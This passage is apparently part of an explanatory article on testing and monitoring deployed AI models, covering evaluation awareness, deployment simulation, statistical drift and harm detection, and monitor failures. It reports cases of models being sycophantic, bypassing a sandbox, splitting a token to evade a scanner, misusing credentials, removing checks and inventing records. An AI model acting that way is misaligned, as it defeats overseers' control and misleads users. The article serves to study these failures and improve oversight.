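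The models apparently did worse because they often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because a model looking for planted instructions can mistake a real warning for one. To check whether these inferences affected the results, Hsu and Arnesen gave the models information about the test. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it substantially. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap.

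The effect of evaluation awareness on behavior seems to be small in many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. The gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it appears to be under observation and how often it complies when it doesn't. The paper adds that this and similar studies used only English. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to distrust a test score, but a developer can't infer from it whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than the measured one.

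### Tests made from real conversations

One way to make tests less recognisable is to use real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their version *deployment simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
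4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
5. After release, make the same count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. The last step also lets developers backtest the method on past releases whose outcomes they already know. The researchers did this for earlier models in the GPT-5 series, then made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

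OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also gave a prediction. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts got it right in 7.

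However, on the measure that the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better on average than a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation's forecast was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and worse for the other nine. Its advantage was in the kinds whose rates changed most.

The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the calculation as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software. If the simulated software had matched the real software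 exactly, changes in users' messages would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

That is encouraging for a change between two similar releases a few months apart, but Williams and colleagues warn that it is not evidence of robustness when a model gets a major new ability and people start using it for new things. They also found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of this.

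The researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 used in the LENS experiments. These older conversations from other users gave a less accurate forecast, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecast is still useful for outside auditors, who have no access to a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this approach as a way for governments and independent researchers to run realistic tests.

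The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also simulates one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that develops over several replies by the new model. Developers still need tests that deliberately look for severe failures.

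Models may soon recognise safety tests even when the tests use real conversations. In a statement that Infobae reported in December 2026, OpenAI said that each generation of models is better at noticing tests. If a tool's simulated results are inconsistent, a model may recognise the setting as artificial even though the conversation began with a real user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's pre-release tests failed to catch a problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

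The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

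A wrong training objective explains this case best. Users' ratings are an imperfect measure of a good answer, and training pushed the model towards replies that users rate highly, much as over-optimisation of a reward model does. The trial with real users could not expose the problem because it also measured what users liked. Its result was wrong even though there was little distribution shift, as the users came from the real population at the right time.

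The faulty model got through because a test for sycophancy was missing. OpenAI says that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This change in use made sycophancy more dangerous and may be why nobody had made a sycophancy test a condition of release. But the change did not cause the sycophancy, since the same users got more balanced replies when OpenAI restored the earlier version of the model.

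### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

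This is the clearest case of distribution shift among the three. The right response to someone in danger is the same after a hundred messages, but the input is very different from a typical short chat, which makes this covariate shift. However, OpenAI did not publish the lengths of its training conversations, and long conversations differ from short ones in more than length. People may keep returning to the same painful subject or press the model to change its answer, and a model that has learned to be agreeable might do so. A wrong objective could therefore also have contributed.

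A test on randomly sampled messages would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain one or two such messages, and probably none from a very long conversation. OpenAI therefore built a test from difficult long conversations based on real situations, and reported that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability.

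The company chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the figure of up to 5% is not an estimate of the failure rate in actual use. The right answer is also sometimes uncertain. Clinicians who rated responses in this area and related ones agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced changes to help the model recognise risk that builds up gradually.

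### The long-horizon model of 2026

The third case was confined to internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access, the model did things that the existing tests had not revealed.

In one task, the model was told to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was using, which said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model ran in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had stopped when they reached this block, but this one spent an hour finding a way around it.

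In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of password, to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It had found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions made them behave better for longer. This supports distribution shift as part of the explanation, since OpenAI's safety tests had mostly covered shorter tasks. The company could also have run at least some longer tests before giving staff access.

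The model described how it was evading the scanner, so forgetting that the scanner was there can't explain what it did with the token. A training objective that rewarded finishing tasks without sufficiently penalising such methods would better fit the facts. OpenAI's account doesn't establish this explanation, but the company reports that further training made the model less likely to take unauthorised actions in pursuit of the user's goal.

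OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, missing only some of low severity. This is weak evidence for the repair because the situations came from the same episode that had prompted the safeguards, so success on them resembles a good score on training data. Stronger evidence came from several weeks of renewed use, in which the company saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

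### Cases since July 2026

Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". Citing its August 2026 Risk Report, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Infobae's December 2026 report lists further findings from OpenAI, whose auditing programs had used large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Some models had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, and others had removed checks that blocked them or invented records without telling the user. In an earlier incident at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent also switched off security alerts sent through Slack.

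The agent with the security alerts applied a reasonable instruction far too broadly. A test could catch this mistake by combining a ban on messages with an alert that must still go out, but testers would first have to think of that combination. The other findings look more like the long-horizon model's evasion of the scanner, since removing a check can help a model finish a task even on the kinds of input it was trained on. For these findings, adding unfamiliar inputs to the tests would help less than penalising the shortcut in training and checking how the model reached its result.

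## Monitoring after release

A developer can't test a model on next year's messages, so someone has to keep checking it while people use it. Monitoring can detect changes in the inputs and increases in harm. Detecting a change in the inputs requires only a log of incoming messages, but many such changes do no harm. Detecting an increase in harm requires fresh judgements of the model's replies, usually from people.

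### Have the inputs changed?

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of running one on the inputs of a deployed model. For the pharmacy, a typical version would work as follows:

1. Take a sample of messages from a period when the assistant worked well, and a sample of recent ones.
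2. Turn each message into a short list of numbers, such as the probabilities that an existing classifier gives to each topic.
3. For each of these numbers, calculate the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic*. This is the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of the two samples that lie at or below that value.
4. Convert each gap into a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution.
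5. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the acceptable false-alarm rate divided by the number of tests. With 32 numbers and a rate of 5%, the limit is 0.16%. This *Bonferroni correction* allows for the fact that 32 tests have more chances of a false alarm than one.

In experiments on images, using a classifier's outputs in step 2 worked best. But any such summary loses information, so some shifts can leave its numbers unchanged.

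Larger samples let the test detect smaller changes, including ones that don't matter. With 1,000 messages in each sample, a single KS test at the 5% level detects a gap of about six percentage points between the cumulative distributions. With 100,000 in each, it detects a gap of about 0.6 points. Suppose one of the numbers clearly separated hay-fever questions from the rest. If those questions rose from 3% to 4% of messages in spring, the test with the larger samples would raise an alarm, even if the assistant answered them all correctly. But no test on the inputs alone can detect a lowered painkiller dose, as explained earlier.

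Rabanser and colleagues suggest a partial check on whether a shift is harmful. A program learns to tell old messages from new ones, and people then label the messages that it most confidently identifies as new. For the pharmacy, these might be messages from Polish parents. If the assistant handles them badly, the shift is probably harmful. The check doesn't help with the painkiller, because those messages don't look new.

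In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran the KS test continuously on the scores of four safety classifiers, comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or requests in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay between the change and the alarm was 39.7 prompts.

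That speed reflects an extreme change, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts were new, the test with a window of 100 detected the change at least 80% of the time only if new prompts made up 20% or more of the traffic. Another method, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected the change when new prompts made up 4% of the traffic, after about 930 prompts. But in two runs Leong reports on more varied harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one and stayed below 7% in the other.

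Varied traffic was also a problem for the KS test. When Leong calibrated one classifier's alarm on a single collection of harmless prompts and then added other harmless material, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the broader mixture reduced it to 2.6%. A developer therefore has to calibrate the alarm on the traffic the service actually receives and recalibrate it when harmless traffic changes.

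### Has harm increased?

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift does harm, whatever its form. For example, an epidemic can change how common a disease is while a mutation changes its symptoms, so neither label shift nor covariate shift describes the situation. The shift harms patients if it makes the model's diagnoses worse.

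Measuring the rate of unsafe conversations requires labels. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles a million conversations a day, and pharmacists label a random 1,000 of them as safe or unsafe. At the old rate of 0.1%, they find one unsafe conversation a day on average. When group B grows from 1% to 20% of users, as in the earlier example, the rate rises to 1.04% and they find about ten a day on average.

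The pharmacy could raise an alarm on any day with six or more unsafe conversations. After the rise, about 95% of days would trigger the alarm. Without a rise, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is about 0.06%, but the chance of at least one grows to about 20% over a year and nearly 90% over ten years.

A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. A simple one keeps a running score of the evidence:

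1. Start the score at 1.
2. Label a randomly chosen conversation.
3. Multiply the score by 10 if the conversation was unsafe and by 0.991 if it was safe.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 100, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The multipliers compare a harm rate of 1% with the old rate of 0.1%. An unsafe conversation is ten times as likely at the higher rate, and a safe one is 0.990/0.999 = 0.991 times as likely. If the true rate is still 0.1%, the expected multiplier is

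0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1,

so the score does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to one in a hundred. At a rate of 1.04%, the score typically gets there after three or four hundred conversations, well within the first day.

Smaller increases take longer to detect. If the rate only doubled to 0.2%, and the pharmacy chose multipliers to match, the score would take nearly two weeks to reach 100. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a general version of this result for one such method, whose expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift increases the model's loss.

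The simple test assumes that the pharmacy knows the old rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method instead uses the labelled test data to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the old loss. It also calculates a lower bound L on the average loss in use, updates L as labels arrive, and raises an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where ε is the largest increase the developer will tolerate. The bound L is *anytime-valid*, which means that with a stated probability it is correct at every moment of monitoring. If the chance of error is 2.5% for each bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, even one that is still going on. The method requires only that the loss have a known range and that the labelled examples be independent. Labels may arrive late, but then so does the alarm.

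Both tests can be slow to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. On a typical day, with one unsafe conversation in 1,000, the evidence score falls to about a thousandth of its previous value, so after a quiet year it would be far too small to recover quickly. The bound L can also be slow because it applies to the average loss since monitoring began. If ε is 0.1 percentage points and the harm rate rises to 1.04% after a year at 0.1%, the average would take more than six weeks to pass 0.2%, even with every conversation labelled.

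Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any test does. More tests mean more chances of a false alarm. A developer can either accept occasional false alarms and control the average time between them, or give each new test a smaller share of the total allowed false-alarm probability. For example, the test that starts on day j could get 1%/(j(j + 1)), which adds up to 1% over all days. The score of a test started on day 365 would then have to reach about 13 million instead of 100. At a harm rate of 1.04%, reaching that score would still take only a little over a day.

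Random sampling fails for very rare harms. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would appear in a daily sample of 1,000 about once every 1,000 days. Even if the harm became ten times as common, it would appear only about once every 100 days. To find such harms, a developer has to target conversations likely to contain them. Suppose a safety classifier flags 1,000 of a million daily conversations, including 80% of those with the rare harm. Reviewers who read all the flagged conversations would find about four cases every five days, with the same effort as reading the random sample.

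### Many model labels and a few human ones

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many of a judge's labels with a few human ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

harm rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample).

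Suppose the judge marks 0.6% of 15,000 conversations as unsafe. In another 1,000 conversations, the judge marks 0.7% as unsafe and pharmacists mark 1.0%. The corrected estimate is 0.6 + (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.9%. On average, this correction removes the judge's error, even if the judge is biased. A developer can also give the judge's labels less weight when they have matched human labels poorly in recent data.

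Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from established benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received 16 questions, only one of which had a true answer attached. After step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions that another model had failed to answer. The running average of the error rate passed the limit at about step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only true answers raised one at about step 530.

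This therefore saved about 30 of the 250 human labels collected between crossing the limit and the ordinary alarm. A better judge saved more, and with GPT-4.1 as judge and the weight adjusted to recent data, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have delayed all the alarms.

Savings may be much smaller for rare harms. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a judge flags 80% of them but also 5% of harmless ones. With 15 judge labels for each human one, as in the experiment, even the best weighting would reduce the estimate's variance by only about 1%. Nearly all the judge's flags would be mistakes, so the number of flags would contain little information about the harm rate. If the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, the reduction would be about a third.

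Some methods use no human labels after release. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods need difficult-to-check assumptions about how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy. In their image experiment, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the test.

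### Alarms within one conversation

The tests above detect a problem with the service as a whole. A monitor can also try to stop an individual reply before it does harm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method in which a second model scores the safety of the output as it is generated, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

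To set the threshold, a developer collects n safe conversations and counts how many, k, would trigger an alarm at each possible value. The method chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the acceptable false-alarm rate.

With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, at most 49 of the conversations may trigger an alarm. This procedure, called *conformal risk control*, keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average if the labelled and new conversations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits the rate with high probability instead of on average.

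The monitor can keep false alarms within their limit and still miss many harmful conversations. On one collection of harmful conversations, it caught nearly all of them using scores from a model trained specifically for that task. On another, using scores from Meta's Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80%. The false-alarm rate stayed within its limit in both cases.

False alarms can also greatly outnumber real ones. If 1,000 of a million daily conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful conversations and stops 5% of harmless ones will stop 800 harmful conversations and nearly 50,000 harmless ones. Having a person check each alarm before stopping the conversation would avoid interrupting harmless customers, but the pharmacy would need enough staff to make about 50,000 checks a day.

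A population or temporal shift breaks the exchangeability assumption. If Llama Guard gave lower safety scores to Polish messages, for instance, the alarm would interrupt harmless Polish conversations too often. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is difficult to justify in deployment because users adapt to earlier replies and developers change the model, its tools and the documents it searches. Xie suggests that when a monitor detects a change, the old guarantees may not hold until someone recalibrates them. Meanwhile, the developer might send more cases to human reviewers, fall back to a safer system or suspend the affected feature.

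Leong tried to automate this adjustment with *conformal prediction*. The classifier gives a set of possible labels ("harmful", "harmless" or both) and passes the case to a person unless the set contains exactly one label. The target for *coverage*, the share of cases in which the set contains the right label, was 90%. After detecting a shift, the program reweighted the old labelled examples by estimated density ratios.

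For one classifier, a shift to paraphrased harmful requests reduced coverage from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting restored it to 78.5%. Reweighting barely changed coverage for the other three on this shift, because the program that estimated the ratios separated old from new examples perfectly and so gave every old example the same minimum weight. Reducing each classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers made the two groups harder to separate. On a shift to known jailbreak prompts, this raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma.

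These gains do not show that a developer can do without fresh labels. Leong's old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the share of harmful examples had changed as well as the inputs. He also did not measure how often the adjusted classifiers abstained, and a classifier can reach 100% coverage by abstaining every time, that is, by always giving both labels.

The table compares what each method guarantees after a shift.

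| Method | Human labels | Guarantee | After a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on inputs | None | Limits alarms when the inputs have not changed | Harmless changes also cause alarms |
| Sequential test of the harm rate | Continuous supply | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm | Holds for any shift |
| Combined human and judge labels | A few at every step | Same | Holds even if the judge gets worse, but alarms may come later |
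| Threshold within a conversation | At calibration | Limits the share of safe conversations stopped | Lost until recalibration |
| Conformal reweighting | At calibration | Coverage, if only the inputs change and the density ratios are accurate | No guarantee for Leong's version |

### When the monitor is out of date

A judge or classifier used as a monitor also has a training cutoff. A judge as out of date as the pharmacy's assistant would mark the old painkiller dose as safe. If 2% of conversations concern that dose, pharmacists who know the new rule would find about 20 errors in a random sample of 1,000, while the judge might find none. New slang can cause similar failures in a safety classifier.

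A monitor that misses more harm can make the service look safer. In the earlier example, a classifier that caught 80% of a rare harm led the pharmacists to about four cases every five days. If new wording reduced that share to 20% and the harm stayed just as common, they would find about one case every five days. To tell whether harm had fallen or the classifier had got worse, they would need to label a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag, or test it again on recent harmful examples.

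An update to the language model can suddenly cause the same problem. Some monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. A probe trained on one version may not work on the next, because an update can change how the model represents the same sentence.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated model updates by adding noise to the internal representations of toxic and harmless comments. They measured how often a classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. At a noise level of about 0.02, this rate fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and in 72% of its errors it was more than 80% confident.

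This is weak evidence that a small update would have the same effect. The paper describes the change as a rotation of about one degree, but its formula for random noise implies a much larger one. Each representation has a length of 1 and contains at least 896 numbers. For 896 numbers, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each has a combined length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which would turn the representation by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change representations in other ways. The experiment does show that a classifier can fail almost completely while remaining confident, so average confidence is a poor way to detect failure.

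Confident errors also weaken a common way of saving money, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes difficult cases to a stronger one. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole text instead of adding one token at a time. A small probe scores every revision, and the system sends a case to a larger probe if too many scores fall close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The number of close scores predicted the small probe's errors well on the data tested. But if an update made the small probe confidently wrong, the system would not send those cases to the larger probe.

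Changing the judge can cause a simpler failure. Reasoning models use tokens on hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens per response, Leong got no valid safety score from OpenAI's o3, OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on any of 100 prompts. The monitoring program recorded a default score each time. A developer who switched to one of these judges without raising the limit could mistake the defaults for real results, so the program should count an empty response as a failure.

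Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every model update and checking it on newly labelled examples before release. The examples should include recent harmful requests and the updated model's replies, since a classifier that passes on last year's examples may still fail on this year's. Retraining on labels from the old judge would not help in the painkiller case, because those labels contain the same outdated answer, so people with current knowledge have to supply at least some of the labels.

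### Practice, legal duties and private conversations

Developers already use several of these methods. Liu and colleagues, citing other researchers, report that Google uses probes to monitor Gemini. OpenAI counted known kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations to check its deployment simulation, and added monitoring to its long-horizon model. Counting known misbehaviour can reveal that a problem has become more common, but it will miss harms nobody has defined.

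Some laws require developers to report serious harm after release. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. For systems it classifies as high-risk, the Act also requires a plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

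Neither law sets a sample size or a statistical alarm threshold. A duty to report incidents works only if someone notices them. If the pharmacy's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.1% to 1.04%, those replies might not cause a reportable injury. A developer that waited for such an injury would learn of the shift much later than a developer that labelled a sample of replies every day.

Labelling that sample means reading private conversations. EU data protection law treats health information as a special category, which organisations may use only under specific conditions, such as explicit consent. It also requires them to use no more personal data than their purpose needs. Many of the pharmacy's messages contain health information, so the pharmacy would need a legal basis for having staff read them, and would have to limit who reads them and how long it keeps them.

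Developers can reduce the intrusion by having a model classify messages, as OpenAI did in its study of how people use ChatGPT, or by removing names and other identifying details first. Both make monitoring less accurate. The model may be out of date, as described above, and removing details can hide the fact that makes a reply dangerous. For example, if the patient's age is removed, a pharmacist reviewing the conversation can't tell that the assistant gave an adult's dose for a two-year-old.

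Letting people opt out creates another gap, because those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose a fifth of users refuse to have their conversations read, and they get an unsafe reply 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. The true rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.18%,

but a sample from the remaining users gives 0.1%, however large it is. If the refusers' rate then doubled, a sequential test on that sample would raise no alarm.
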